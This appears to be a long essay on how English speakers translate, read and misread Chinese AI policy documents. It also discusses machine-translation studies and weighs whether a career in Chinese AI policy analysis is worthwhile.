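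The economist Bryan Caplan replied in 2007 that Tetlock had deliberately left out questions experts would find too easy, so the study understated what experts know. Tetlock's own results give this some support, because the experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates.

A forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015 led to another popular claim, that the best amateurs beat professional analysts with access to secrets by about 30 percent. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the evidence in 2022 and found the claim too strong. The organizers had combined the two groups' forecasts in different ways, and when both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well.

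In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 people with excellent forecasting records and 80 subject experts about AI and other global risks. When it later checked the questions whose answers were known, it found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Both had underestimated AI progress. The forecasters gave about a 2 percent chance, and the experts about 9 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

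These results suggest that a China specialist's forecast of AI progress deserves about as much weight as one from a well-informed outsider. They are weaker evidence about forecasts of Chinese regulation, because Tetlock asked mostly about leaders, economies and conflicts, which any expert could follow in the news. Being able to read Chinese may help much more in predicting what a Chinese ministry will do with a draft regulation.

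### Why fluent readers disagree

Specialists who read Chinese equally well can still rely on different evidence. Toner, Xiao and Ding drew on conversations with Chinese researchers and a review of Chinese models, in which 17 used Nvidia chips and only three used Chinese ones. Ding told Asterisk that the review covered 2020 to 2022 and might have missed newer work. Someone who tracked test scores each month would probably have noticed China's improvement sooner, but those scores would not have shown whether Chinese factories were using the models.

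Employers may matter too. When they wrote their paper, Triolo worked for Eurasia Group, a consultancy, after more than 25 years in the US government. Goodrich was a vice president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies. A chip lobby has an interest in how Americans see China, but it could cite either China's weakness to argue that export restrictions are unnecessary or China's ambition to ask for subsidies. Both men disclosed their jobs in the biographies at the end of the paper.

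Specialists also draw on different historical comparisons. Ding's research on past industrial revolutions led him to conclude that the United States rose mainly by spreading new machine tools across its industries rather than by inventing the most important technologies. He therefore cares less than others about who has the best model. Two Oxford scholars, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, compared China in 2020 with Japan in the 1980s and thought China even less likely to overtake the United States. Toner, Xiao and Ding recalled the imaginary bomber and missile gaps of the Cold War, while others called the 2017 plan a "Sputnik moment". Translation can't settle which comparison fits, and people who can read the same Chinese sentences have also continued to disagree about whether Beijing is aiming for AGI.

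Writers choose different facts for different audiences. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A day later, Gul (2026) contrasted America's three leading developers with China's dozens in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. Both can be right, because a country can have many strong companies without having the best one. In 2023, Toner, Xiao and Ding were writing for Americans who were deciding whether to regulate AI. "Years, not months" was more persuasive to that audience than an estimate of one and a half to two years would have been.

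### What readers can ask for

A reader who knows no Chinese can still test a specialist's claim by asking for the original phrase and a literal translation. Triolo and Goodrich could not have pointed to a Chinese word for "dominate" in the plan's goals for 2030.

It also helps to ask who issued a document, whether it is binding and whether it is still in force. These questions would have caught the outdated draft in Ding's 2024 essay. For claims about capability, it helps to ask when the data end and whether the gap is measured in months, percent or index points.

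Specialists who make forecasts should give a date, a measure and a probability. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese lab will overtake its American rivals on a major leaderboard, such as Artificial Analysis's. Anyone could score that prediction if it also had a deadline and a probability. The article leaves open whether a Chinese lab will stay first "long enough to change market perception", which would be much harder to score.

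Readers can also ask what a specialist predicted two or three years ago. One who has made some mistakes and can explain them is probably a better guide than one whose claims have always been too vague to be proved wrong.

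## Who translates Chinese AI policy, what machine translation changes, and whether corrections are heard

Asking for the original phrase only helps if someone has published the Chinese alongside a careful translation, which is usually the case for China's main AI documents. A few small teams at universities and think tanks do most of this work, because the US government, which used to share translations on a much larger scale, no longer releases them.

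### The government service that closed

During the Cold War, the CIA's Foreign Broadcast Information Service translated speeches, newspaper articles and official documents from across the Communist bloc. The public could read many of these translations from 1974, later by paid subscription, and scholars cited them widely in articles and dissertations. The CIA ended this access on 31 December 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Cuts Off Public Access to Its Translated News Reports* (2014). The public had been without the service for three and a half years when the State Council released its AI plan in July 2017.

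Access then shrank inside the government too. In June 2019 officials shut down OpenSource.gov, a website for government staff, and moved its contents to networks that few people outside the intelligence agencies can use. Larry Wortzel, a member of the US-China Commission, said that anyone without access to the classified network now had "to read Chinese" to work from Chinese sources. *Improved Access to Open Source Intelligence Urged*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes him and also gives the case for secrecy. Publishing translations can infringe copyright, foreign texts can be deliberately deceptive, and a translation can alert a foreign government to something it revealed by accident. These reasons are weak for a plan the State Council has posted on its own website.

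Congress has considered several replacements. Dawn's *US congressmen reach back into Cold War armoury to counter China* describes a 2021 House bill to fund a China-focused translation center at $80 million a year for five years. In November 2022 the US-China Commission made a public translation center the first recommendation of its annual report. Soon afterward, Tanner Greer and Matt Ellison wrote in The National Interest's *To Rescue China Policy, Knock Down Language Barriers* that the bill and the Commission's earlier requests had produced no results.

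Two of the bill's sponsors tried again in April 2024. The version described in *Castro, Gallagher, Baldwin Introduce Open Translation Center Act* (Office of Congressman Joaquin Castro, 2024) would require the center to explain documents as well as translate them. The center would publish profiles of important leaders, definitions of key phrases, and accounts of how a government's policies had changed.

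Others have suggested using existing institutions and sources. An article in War on the Rocks proposes reviving the old service through an institution such as the Library of Congress, mainly so that the public can read Chinese military writing. *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency* (Cheng, 2020) proposes an "air traffic controller" to direct researchers to the best source for each kind of information. This would cost much less than a translation center but would mostly help people who already know what they are looking for.

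### The projects that fill the gap

DigiChina is a network of contributors from different institutions, and Graham Webster runs it from Stanford. Webster told Hendrix (2025) in *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* that the project began mostly by translating raw policy documents, but that translation had since become "a little less important". DigiChina now also publishes reports on particular regulatory topics.

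DigiChina's *How China talks about 'agentic AI'* (2025) compares the Chinese terms for an AI agent. Some contain 代理, a word for someone who acts on another's behalf, while others contain 智能体, an "intelligent entity", which puts more weight on the system's independence. A 2024 report by a state think tank used both kinds of term. English translators will usually write "agent" for all of them, so their readers can't see that Chinese writers have yet to settle on a term.

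CSET, at Georgetown University, has an in-house translation team and hires outside translators. Its translation manager, Ben Murphy, spent 14 years at the CIA, according to CSET's biography of him. He maintains a glossary of more than 15,000 Chinese terms, which has been public since December 2024. ETO, a CSET project that publishes data tools, describes him as the glossary's "sole creator and final arbiter" and warns that many entries are tentative and some are wrong. Having one editor keeps the glossary consistent but makes it depend heavily on Murphy staying in the job.

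According to CSIS's *Interpret*, the Washington think tank set up its translation library, Interpret: China, in February 2022 with money from the Ford Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The project's website now names only Carnegie as a supporter. Greer's Center for Strategic Translation followed late that year and publishes speeches and essays by Party-affiliated intellectuals in both Chinese and English.

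Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter grew out of an internship. While researching a report at Oxford, he found a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by Tencent and a state think tank, and began emailing translated chapters to colleagues. He says in McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding* that he usually translates one full article, blog post or white paper a week. China Law Translate focuses on legislation and produced the widely used English text of the generative AI measures. ChinaTalk mixes translation with interviews and commentary.

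These projects have made most of the important national AI documents available in English, but they depend on a few foundations, universities and individuals. In Made in China Journal's *What Is the Purpose of 'China-Watching' in the United States Today?* (2025), a former employee of China Digital Times, which also translates Chinese material, describes being laid off in fall 2025 after the site lost funding as an indirect result of Trump administration policies. For comparison, the 2021 bill would have provided $400 million over five years.

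### How a careful translation is made

CSET's translation of Yuan's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a January 2025 interview with the AI scientist Song-Chun Zhu, shows most of the steps. The translation is dated 17 days after the Chinese article's publication.

Before a text is translated, someone has to choose it. CSET takes requests through an online form and reserves the right to decline them, put some ahead of others, or limit who sees the result. CSIS chooses with the help of subject experts and considers who the author and publisher work for. These choices matter as much as the wording, because a library that contained only Chinese articles about military AI, or only articles about AI safety, would mislead its readers even if every translation were perfect.

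The translators then record where the text came from. On the first page, CSET explains that the interview appeared in an outlet run by a state news agency whose intended readers include overseas Chinese and foreigners. Knowing this helps readers interpret Zhu's remarks about winning a global struggle over "the narrative". The page also links to the Chinese article and to an archived copy, in case the original changes or disappears.

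An outside company, Etcetera Language Group, translated the interview, and Murphy edited it. The glossary helps keep terms consistent across documents. It normally uses an organization's official English name, but Murphy makes exceptions for names he considers misleading. For example, he writes "Central Propaganda Department", although the Party calls it the "Central Publicity Department" in English. The Chinese word, 宣传, covers both meanings and sounds less sinister than "propaganda", so his choice is a judgment about the department as well as the word.

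The translation gives the Chinese in parentheses where the English might lose some of the meaning. Footnotes explain terms that have no close English equivalent, such as "self-media" (自媒体), which means accounts that individuals run on social media. One footnote explains why the translators chose "general purpose AI" over "AGI".

The translators still added "The Race to" to the English headline, although nothing in the Chinese title corresponds to it. But the Chinese title is directly below, so anyone who reads Chinese can easily notice the difference.

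DigiChina's translators also took precautions with the 2017 plan. *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017) names all four of them in its introduction, thanks an outside reader for comments, and gives an email address for corrections. When Webster reposted the translation in October 2018, he changed only the plan's English name. The online version still mistranslates "ethics" as "theories" when it lists an impact on "legal and social theories" among the risks of AI, so either nobody reported the mistake or it was reported and not fixed.

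The Center for Strategic Translation adds an essay to each document it translates, explaining how authoritative the document is and what its authors wanted. Greer argues in *Introducing the Center for Strategic Translation*, published on The Scholar's Stage, that translation alone is not enough for readers who don't know the Party's slogans. He and Ellison feared that without the essays, only the experts who could already read the Chinese would be able to use the English.

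### What machines do well and badly

Machine translation now gives anyone a readable English version of a Chinese policy within minutes of its release. The remaining doubts are about how well it handles ambiguous terms, political tone and context.

In *Faithful or evasive?*, Zhu and Yin (2026) tested four Chinese and four American models in March and April 2026. They put each of 20 political and policy terms in a sentence and wrote five English versions: a faithful one, a fluent one, one adapted to Western readers, a vague or hedged one, and one that kept some of the Chinese. Each model ranked the five versions three times.

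All eight models ranked the faithful version first overall. Its average rank was 1.40, where 1 is best, compared with 2.65 for the fluent version and 3.64 for the hedged one. The Chinese and American models did not differ significantly, although with only four of each, the test could have detected only a very large difference. These results are fairly good evidence against the fear that Chinese models will quietly soften political language when they translate. But the models were ranking existing translations, and they might behave differently when writing their own.

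The study also shows how hard it is to define a "faithful" translation. One of its terms is 韬光养晦, a phrase associated with China's cautious foreign policy after 1989 that literally means something like hiding one's light and cultivating obscurity. The study's faithful version, "hiding one's capabilities while biding one's time", adds the idea of waiting for a better moment. Its fluent version, "keeping a low profile", does not. When a model selects the first version, its translation supports one side of an old argument about Chinese intentions.

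Zhu and Yin advise people to check how models translate new policy terms. This is sensible because, as they point out, several models changed their rankings from one try to the next on new terms such as "dual control of carbon emissions". The steadiest model gave stable rankings for all 20 terms and the least steady for only 11. Zhu and Yin also believe that models hedge more on new terms, but their own average rankings, where lower is better, show the opposite. The hedged version did worse on new terms (3.77) than on established ones (3.52), while the faithful version did better (1.29 compared with 1.49).

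When models write their own translations, they may lose more of the political tone. *A tale of two contexts* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4o with human interpreters and found that the model translated more literally but also weakened important ideological expressions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this may no longer be true of the best models.

*Differentiating DeepSeek AI-generated translations from NMT translations and human translations* (Zhang, Ji and Zou, 2026) compares a newer system, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Google Translate with the Chinese government's own translators on a series of official white papers. The clearest difference was in the use of words such as "because" and "this" to show how one point led to another. The human translators used the most, Google Translate used fewer, and DeepSeek used the fewest. Using only features of style, the best statistical method correctly identified which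 of the three had produced a passage between 67 and 81 percent of the time, depending on how strict the test was. Guessing would have been right a third of the time.

Part of DeepSeek's weakness may come from its instructions. The researchers told it to translate numbered sentences one by one, without merging, splitting or reordering any, and good translators often do all three. The study also measured style, not accuracy. Adding "therefore" can make an argument easier to follow, but it can introduce a causal link that the Chinese text leaves open.

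Accuracy is harder to measure at scale. Zhang, Beard and colleagues (2026), in *Automated evaluation of LLMs for effective machine translation of Mandarin Chinese*, used software to compare the meaning and sentiment of translations because expert review would take too long. He and Ghassemiazghandi, in *A BLEU-Based Evaluation of ChatGPT's Chinese-to-English Translation*, scored the translation of a government work report with BLEU, which counts how many words and short phrases match an existing translation. *How Well Do Large Reasoning Models Translate?* (2025) checked whether the expected English term appeared, and reported that reasoning models use context to resolve ambiguous Chinese.

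Tests of this last kind work well for chemistry or engineering terms but are of little use for a phrase like 世界主要人工智能创新中心, the 2017 plan's goal for 2030. A model that wrote "a major center" would fail if the reference translation had "the primary center", though the model's version is probably closer to the Chinese.

People also ask models to explain documents, and the language of the question can affect the answer. Waight (2026) found that text scripted by the Chinese state appears in language models' training data. Further training on such text made one model more positive about China's leaders and political institutions, and commercial models gave more positive answers when asked in Chinese. A reader who wants to know how much a policy matters should therefore ask in both Chinese and English and compare the answers.

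Comparing DigiChina's English text of the 2017 plan with a current model's translation would still probably have exposed the clearest errors, such as "theories" for "ethics". It would not have settled the choice between "primary" and "major". A model normally picks one translation and doesn't mention the other unless asked, and a reader who knows no Chinese has no reason to ask.

### A forum post about the five-year plan

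In March 2026 someone posted *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* on an online forum. The post quoted the relevant sentence of the 15th Five-Year Plan in Chinese, linked to a government website, and included an English translation ending with "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

The translation was fair. It kept the cautious verb "explore", and "general artificial intelligence" preserved some of the original term's ambiguity. The exaggeration was in the title, which turned exploring paths into a declaration and the ambiguous term into "AGI". The poster noticed that AGI got less than half a sentence in a 140-page document and took this as a sign that the drafters didn't grasp its importance. A simpler explanation is that AGI was not one of their priorities, or that they meant something else by the term.

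A commenter replied that the same Chinese term had been in China's AI plans since 2017, and linked to an article arguing that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" was a better translation. The poster answered, "Certainly changes things. Thank you!"

But after talking to the person who had first pointed out the sentence, the poster objected that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan. Five-year plans set priorities that affect the promotion of provincial leaders, so the new plan would commit state resources in a way the earlier document had not. The commenter agreed that the term was ambiguous and could mean something like AGI, but would not have drawn that conclusion from a machine translation alone. The commenter expected misunderstandings "in both directions".

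The objection was partly right. A five-year plan outranks the 2017 plan, and a term can gain importance by moving from a list of research topics into a higher document. But the five-year plan attaches no money or deadline to the clause, and officials are unlikely to judge a governor on whether the province has explored paths to AGI.

Two amateurs, neither of whom mentioned knowing Chinese, thus needed only a few short comments to work through the translation of the term and the rank of the document. They had the text from the start, but the poster had looked for English commentary on the sentence and found little, so they lacked an explanation from someone who knew how such plans work. The correction changed the poster's mind, at least for a while, but the title stayed the same. Anyone who saw only the title would have read that China had declared AGI development part of its plan.

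### Were the corrections heard?

Other cases can be compared by asking what the speaker lacked and what happened after a better account was available.

| Case | Was there an English text? | What went wrong | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| First news stories on the 2017 plan | No, only reporters' own extracts | Headlines about dominance | A full translation after 12 days, when most of the stories had run |
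| Eric Schmidt's speech, November 2017 | Yes, for over three months | "Dominate" and a dropped "some" | Defense One repeated the claims |
| $150 billion as government spending | Yes | An industry target taken for a budget | CSET published an estimate of real spending in 2019; the error was in an academic article in 2022 |
| Draft chatbot rules as law, 2023 | Yes | The document's status | Ding corrected an interviewer; PauseAI still had related errors in April 2026 |
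| The US-China Commission's AGI proposal, 2024 | Yes, and its summary of the 2017 plan was fair | No Chinese evidence of a race to AGI | The Commission's members defended it on other grounds |
| The forum post, March 2026 | Yes | The title, and the term's ambiguity | The poster accepted a correction, then qualified it |

Corrections worked best in conversation, when a specialist or a well-informed reader could answer the person who had made the mistake, but most people who repeat a mistake about Chinese policy never have such a conversation. Asterisk printed Ding's exchange with its interviewer about the draft chatbot rules, so its readers saw the error and the correction together.

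CSET's spending estimate had a wider effect, since it became the standard answer to inflated figures. It probably spread further than objections to a word like "dominate" because journalists could put a number in a headline. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI still told Congress that China was far outspending the United States.

Specialists have access to policymakers. Dahlia Peterson, then a CSET analyst, testified to the US-China Commission about how China educates its workforce, and former CSET staff helped write the 2022 chip controls. Neither example shows that a corrected translation changed what officials did. The chip controls also show that better knowledge of China does not necessarily lead to milder policy.

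The clearest sign of influence in an official text, though a small one, is that the Commission's 2024 report summarizes the 2017 plan fairly. Good English sources may have helped, though nobody has shown which ones the staff used. The summary did not visibly change the report's main recommendation, the AGI program.

Two years earlier, the Commission's main recommendation had been the public translation center. Its members evidently believed that Americans needed to read more Chinese documents, but their case for the AGI program didn't depend on any such documents. One commissioner had advised the others to assume that China might surprise them. People who reason this way have decided that published documents can't settle the question, which is different from ignoring a translation.

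Laws, regulations or budgets that changed because someone corrected a misreading are harder to find. Some such changes may go unrecorded, since an official who drops a bad quotation from a draft has no reason to announce it, so the public record probably understates how often corrections work. The record also contains many errors that persisted for years after the right answer was easy to find.

### Text, context or audience

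A lack of translations is now the smallest part of the problem for national AI policy, because a machine can produce a rough one before the first news stories appear. Translations are still scarce for the many provincial plans, military journals and think-tank papers that no human translator will ever reach. Machines can translate those too, but someone has to know that a document exists and is worth reading. Finding and selecting such documents was part of what the old government service did for its subscribers.

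Missing context explains more of the errors. The $150 billion mistake, the confusion over draft rules and much of the argument on the forum came from people who had a usable English text but did not know what a figure measured, whether a rule was in force or how much a five-year plan commits officials to. Some remedies are easy. DigiChina could restore the list of addressees it omitted from the 2017 notice, and translators could state the issuer, legal status and any later version at the top of every translation.

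Context helps only people who look for it, and people who find a misreading useful have little reason to look. OpenAI's 2025 warning that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to "overtake us by 2030" came nearly eight years after an accurate account of the 2030 goal became available. The company may have been repeating what everyone around it said, and its motives are hard to prove, but one more translation would hardly have helped. PauseAI's errors about Chinese chatbot rules persisted in the same way, although they support the opposite policy.

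More translation can help settle disputes over what Beijing has ordered, promised or forbidden, because the documents are the evidence. It will do little to settle disputes over how close China is to AGI or how many chips its laboratories have. The "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s was a dispute of this second kind. Supporters of a new government translation service often point to the Cold War as a model, but the Foreign Broadcast Information Service was translating Soviet material throughout the scare, which ended because of intelligence about the missiles themselves.

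## Is a career in translating and analysing Chinese AI policy worth it?

Good analysis of Chinese AI policy can be useful, but whether it is a good career for a particular person depends on how much one more analyst would add to the work of existing analysts, and on what else that person could do with the years it takes to train.

### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, has published two guides to China-related work. The older one, *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* (2018), covers pandemics, nuclear weapons and factory farming as well as AI, and rates the path "recommended". 80,000 Hours argued that China matters to nearly every global problem but that few people in the West know much about it. Organizations in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways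 to do good, were struggling to find people who understood both China and the organizations' work. 80,000 Hours wanted 10 to 20 such people, with at least three years of relevant study or life in China. In its example, four of them would work on AI.

The current guide, *China-related AI safety and governance*, is more cautious. It rates the path "sometimes recommended", depending on personal fit, and notes that the investigation was shallow. Its main argument is that countries will do too little to make AI safer unless they coordinate, because a country that slows down for safety bears the burden while every country benefits. China and the United States are rivals with different political systems, so coordination would take deliberate effort. 80,000 Hours sees growing interest in AI safety among Chinese scientists and officials as a sign that this effort could succeed.

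In its guide to this career, 80,000 Hours says the median outcome is "to have little impact", because a large impact depends on four conditions that it thinks are unlikely to hold together. The person would have to be in the right place when important decisions are made and have the judgment to improve them, AI would have to bring major dangers or benefits, and coordination would have to be difficult but possible. 80,000 Hours still recommends the path because the impact could be very large if all four conditions held, and because knowledge of China is useful in other jobs. It also warns that people can do harm, for example by acting alone on a mistaken judgment or by helping to arrange a compromise that allows harmful uses of AI.

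Only two of the guide's nine kinds of job, translating AI publications and analyzing Chinese AI at an American or British think tank, consist mainly of explaining China to English readers. Research groups such as GovAI also do some of this work. The other jobs include safety research at Chinese companies and universities, and advising AI companies on policy. An engineer at Alibaba can make a model safer without correcting anyone's reading of a State Council plan, so the argument for coordination doesn't by itself favor translation.

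80,000 Hours also argues that translators are valuable because countries probably need a common understanding of AI's risks before they can agree on what to do about them. It cites Jeffrey Ding's observation that Western coverage of AI quickly appears in Chinese, while much less is translated from Chinese. Native Mandarin speakers can also advise publishers who bring English books on AI safety to China, as some did for *Human Compatible* by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Think-tank analysts can brief officials and talk to reporters, and some take part in unofficial talks with Chinese counterparts.

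80,000 Hours also argues that the field is neglected, so each new person should make more of a difference. It guesses that fewer than 100 people work full-time on coordination between China and the West over AI, but this guess rests partly on a count from October 2021, when three of the 60 people at two organizations worked on China. And the field may be small because few employers will pay for the work.

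Even careful career advice can contain dated evidence about China. The current guide says the Chinese government's spending on AI research is on the same order of magnitude as the American government's, but its source is CSET's estimate for 2018. The 2018 article correctly describes the $150 billion in the 2017 plan as the size of an industry, but it overstates the plan's goal by changing "world-leading level" to "the world leader".

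### A simple model

The value of one more analyst per year can be written as

V = N × p × c × w

Here N is the number of decisions a year that people would make differently if they read Chinese policy differently. The chance that they would misread it without being corrected is p. The chance that the analyst corrects them and they listen is c, counting only corrections nobody else would have made, and w is how much better the right decision is than the wrong one.

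The definition of N excludes many famous cases. One is the US-China Commission's proposal for an AGI program, because the commissioner who suggested it would have done so regardless of what was in Chinese documents.

All the figures in this example are invented, to show how the factors interact:

| Decision | N | p | c | w | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company decides whether it must comply with a Chinese draft rule | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
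| An agency designs a program in response to a Chinese policy | 1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | $10 million | $150,000 |
| A government decides on a major law or an agreement with China | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.01 | $10 billion | $600,000 |

The total is $800,000 a year. If the analyst costs an employer $200,000, the first two rows just cover that, and the third makes the job look well worth the money.

But the third row is worth so much only because of a tiny chance of changing something enormous. Over a 30-year career, the analyst would have about a 1 in 550 chance of improving a national decision. Most people in the job would never do so, which fits 80,000 Hours' view that the typical result is small and the average large. So a believer and a skeptic can agree about nearly everything an analyst will do in a normal year and still disagree about whether the career is worthwhile.

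The worth of the decision, w, affects the total most, because it varies by a factor of 200,000 between the first row and the third, far more than anything else in the table. But analysts can't just choose to work on the biggest decisions, because c tends to fall as w rises. A company lawyer who asks whether a rule is in force wants the answer, while a president deciding on chip exports hears from many advisers and has many reasons to choose either way.

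Among the factors an analyst can influence, c, the chance of being heard, matters most. If it were 0.001 instead of 0.01 for national decisions, the total would fall from $800,000 to $260,000. The lower figure may well be closer to the truth, since there are hardly any recorded cases of a law or budget changing because someone corrected a misreading. An analyst should therefore choose an audience as carefully as a document. A plain two-page memo for a committee's staff the week before a hearing may be worth more than a better translation that the staff never see.

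Machine translation lowers p. If a third of the wrong readings came from the lack of a decent translation, and machine translation prevented all of them, the total would fall by a third, to about $530,000. A third is probably too high for national AI documents, since an English text was already available in most of the known cases of misreading.

The loss is much greater for someone who only translates, because the errors that machines prevent are those a plain translation would have corrected. The remaining work is choosing which documents deserve attention, settling ambiguous terms, and explaining what a text commits officials to do, and most of that is analysis. Machine translation could also raise N. If more people quote Chinese policy because they can now read it in English, more decisions may depend on a reading of it, and more of those readings may lack context.

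The model leaves out benefits that don't come from correcting mistakes. For example, a regulator might copy a good idea from China's rules on labeling AI-generated images, even if no one had misread those rules.

### How many people could do the job

Fewer Americans are learning Chinese than a decade ago. College enrollments rose from 51,382 in 2006 to 61,084 in 2013, then fell to 53,069 in 2016, according to Asia Society's *21st Century Chinese*. The Modern Language Association's census found that they had dropped another 14.3 percent by 2021, to roughly 46,000. Pinyin News' *US postsecondary enrollments in Chinese trending down* reports that graduate enrollments fell from 1,266 to 892. The 2021 census is the latest, but experts cited in De Socio's *Lost in Translation* (2026) say the same trends continue.

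These figures are weaker evidence of a loss of interest in China than they seem. Enrollments in all foreign languages fell by 16.6 percent between 2016 and 2021, so Chinese did slightly better than average. The earlier drop, from 2013 to 2016, was more specific to Chinese, because Japanese and Korean gained students in those years.

The decline in Americans studying in China is much steeper. *Should young Americans study in China?* (Ng, 2026) reports that 1,749 earned academic credit there in 2023–24, down from more than 11,600 a year just before the pandemic. *Where Will the Next Generation of China Hands Come From?* (Camp) cites a separate count from before January 2025, in which American embassy staff contacted Chinese universities and found 1,104. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations puts the number at nearly 15,000 around 2011.

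Chinese state media say China has already met its 2023 target of bringing 50,000 young Americans over for study and exchanges. But most of the visits Beijing has organized last one to three weeks, which is too short to train an analyst.

The US-China Education Trust (USCET), which promotes exchanges between the two countries, expects a "critical shortage" of experts with experience in China within a decade, as today's specialists retire. Its report *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026) notes that most Americans now in China are undergraduates on short programs. Several federal programs that paid for study there remain suspended. In the fall of 2025, the Education Department also cut money that had supported language teaching at American universities since 1958, according to De Socio.

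Falling numbers of students of Chinese don't prove that employers want more of them, since students may be staying away because they see few jobs. *Mandarin's popularity sags, hits plateau in US as enthusiasm wanes* (Jennings) describes a California high school student who chose Spanish because she saw no job future in China. The National Committee also gives fewer economic opportunities as one cause of the decline. A shortage should raise pay and leave jobs vacant. USCET does report that federal agencies have trouble recruiting people who know China, but it attributes this to applicants' worries about security clearances, which don't affect most think-tank jobs.

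USCET's forecast is also about Americans who have lived in China, but many of the people who could analyze Chinese AI policy are Chinese. More than 3 million students from China have studied in the United States since the late 1970s, according to Ross, Doshay and Yang's *Three Decades of Chinese Students in America, 1991-2021*. The number there fell for six years from a peak of 373,000 to about 254,000 in 2025–26, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November. If one in a thousand of the 3 million wanted to do this work, there would be 3,000 candidates, 30 times as many people as 80,000 Hours thinks work in the field.

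Most of these people have other careers, many have gone home, and being able to read Chinese doesn't make someone a policy analyst. Some may also find it harder to stay if the US government adopts its October proposal to charge universities $70,000 for each foreign graduate's first application to work in the country after a degree. Still, native speakers are several years ahead of an American who begins Chinese at 25. 80,000 Hours says that citizenship usually doesn't matter for translation or for work on coordination between China and the West.

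USCET argues that studying China from afar can't replace time in the country. That is more convincing for some questions than others. An analyst in Ohio can establish from published texts whether the generative AI measures are in force, but would find it much harder to learn whether officials in Anhui are enforcing them, or whether a city's data center is standing empty. If people with recent experience of China become rare, this knowledge of local conditions will become scarcer first.

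There is less evidence about jobs than about students. 80,000 Hours says full-time translation jobs specializing in AI safety and governance could be hard to find, and suggests contract work. It is unsure how many full-time jobs research groups such as GovAI can offer China specialists, and thinks leading American and British AI companies may rarely advertise policy jobs focused on China. Think tanks such as CSET and Carnegie employ analysts, but people already in the field can't count on keeping their jobs, as the layoff at China Digital Times showed. There are probably a few dozen suitable employers at most, many of which depend on grants.

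### Other ways to do the same good

Many people who care about Chinese AI policy could do more by staying in another job and consulting someone who reads Chinese. A budget expert who sees "$150 billion" in a news story can ask a colleague what the original number measures, and the answer may take ten minutes. The expert is also more likely to listen to a colleague than to an outside critic, because the two already trust each other. But the expert has to know when to ask. Someone who has never heard that China publishes drafts for comment won't think to check whether a rule is only a draft. This arrangement still needs specialists, but an office of ten might need only one.

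A lawyer or engineer who learns Chinese seems ideally suited to this work, because many errors have been about legal status or what a figure measures, but Chinese takes English speakers about four times as long to learn as most European languages. 80,000 Hours estimates 6 to 18 months of full-time study for conversation and at least several years for the formal written Chinese used in policy documents. In 2018, a year of classes in Beijing cost about $18,000 to $20,000 including living expenses, though a lawyer would lose far more in salary.

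Someone who reads Chinese can learn how Chinese rules are made, or how to read a government budget, in months, which is usually quicker than learning Chinese. An engineer might still benefit from a year or two of Chinese, which could be enough to check a disputed phrase against a machine translation and to notice when one Chinese term has been translated as two English ones. In 2018, 80,000 Hours advised that technical people with strong quantitative and research skills who don't already know Chinese would probably do better to work directly on AI, perhaps with a focus on China, and that still seems right.

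Part-time translation is the easiest way to find out whether anybody wants the work. Ding's newsletter began in much this way. A graduate student could translate one neglected provincial AI plan, add a page on who issued it and what funding comes with it, and send it to ten people who write about Chinese AI. If none of them uses it, the student has learned after a few weekends' work that demand may be weak. However, a part-time translator is unlikely to be available on the day an official needs an answer.

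People with money to give should consider funding a translation project instead of joining one. If a project has laid off a trained translator, a donor who pays to rehire that person adds an experienced worker at once, while a new applicant only adds to the competition for the job. Funding helps less when good people are hard to find. In 2018, 80,000 Hours thought that knowledge was "the key bottleneck" in its work on China. The recent cuts suggest that money is now scarce too, although there are too few cases to tell which is scarcer.

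Journalism is probably the most underrated of these options. Reporters write the first account that most people see, so a reporter who gets a document right can prevent an error that an analyst would spend years correcting. A reporter who read Chinese could have checked the 2017 plan's three steps on the evening of its release. In its older guide, 80,000 Hours recommends reporting on China as a way to gain expertise, and in its newer one it lists journalism among the routes it hasn't investigated in detail. But reporters have less time than think-tank analysts to study each document, and they usually don't write the headline.

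### Three reasons for doubt

The most serious objection is that better texts don't correct errors that people have a reason to make. If so, c in the model is close to zero for a company lobbying for lighter regulation, but it may be higher for the people the company lobbies. A congressional aide who receives the company's submission has to decide whether to repeat its claims, and may be glad of a short note on what the 2017 plan says. This is a reason to write for the aide rather than the company. It only weakly answers the objection for national decisions, because the aide's employer may also have a reason to repeat the error.

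The value of this career is especially doubtful for someone who hopes to end the arms race framing. Misreadings of Chinese documents were not the main cause of that framing, so even perfect readings would change very few of the decisions that follow from it.

Another objection is that specialists disagree and are sometimes wrong. The model includes only the cases in which an analyst replaces a wrong reading with a right one, and it should subtract the cases in which the analyst does the reverse. In the second row of the table, the analyst has a 1.5 percent chance of correcting a wrong reading (0.3 × 0.05). Suppose that when the agency's reading is right, the analyst has a 1 percent chance of talking the agency out of it. The agency would have been right 70 percent of the time, so the chance of doing damage is 0.7 percent, which cuts the row's value from $150,000 to $80,000. At 2 percent,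 the value falls to $10,000.

Influence makes this problem worse, because officials who trust an analyst will also believe the analyst's mistakes. Policymakers who heard in 2023 that Chinese models were "years, not months" behind would have been better off with no forecast. Analysts can reduce the damage by keeping to questions they can answer from the text and by saying when fluent readers disagree. For example, it is useful for an official to know that 通用人工智能 might mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, even though specialists haven't settled which.

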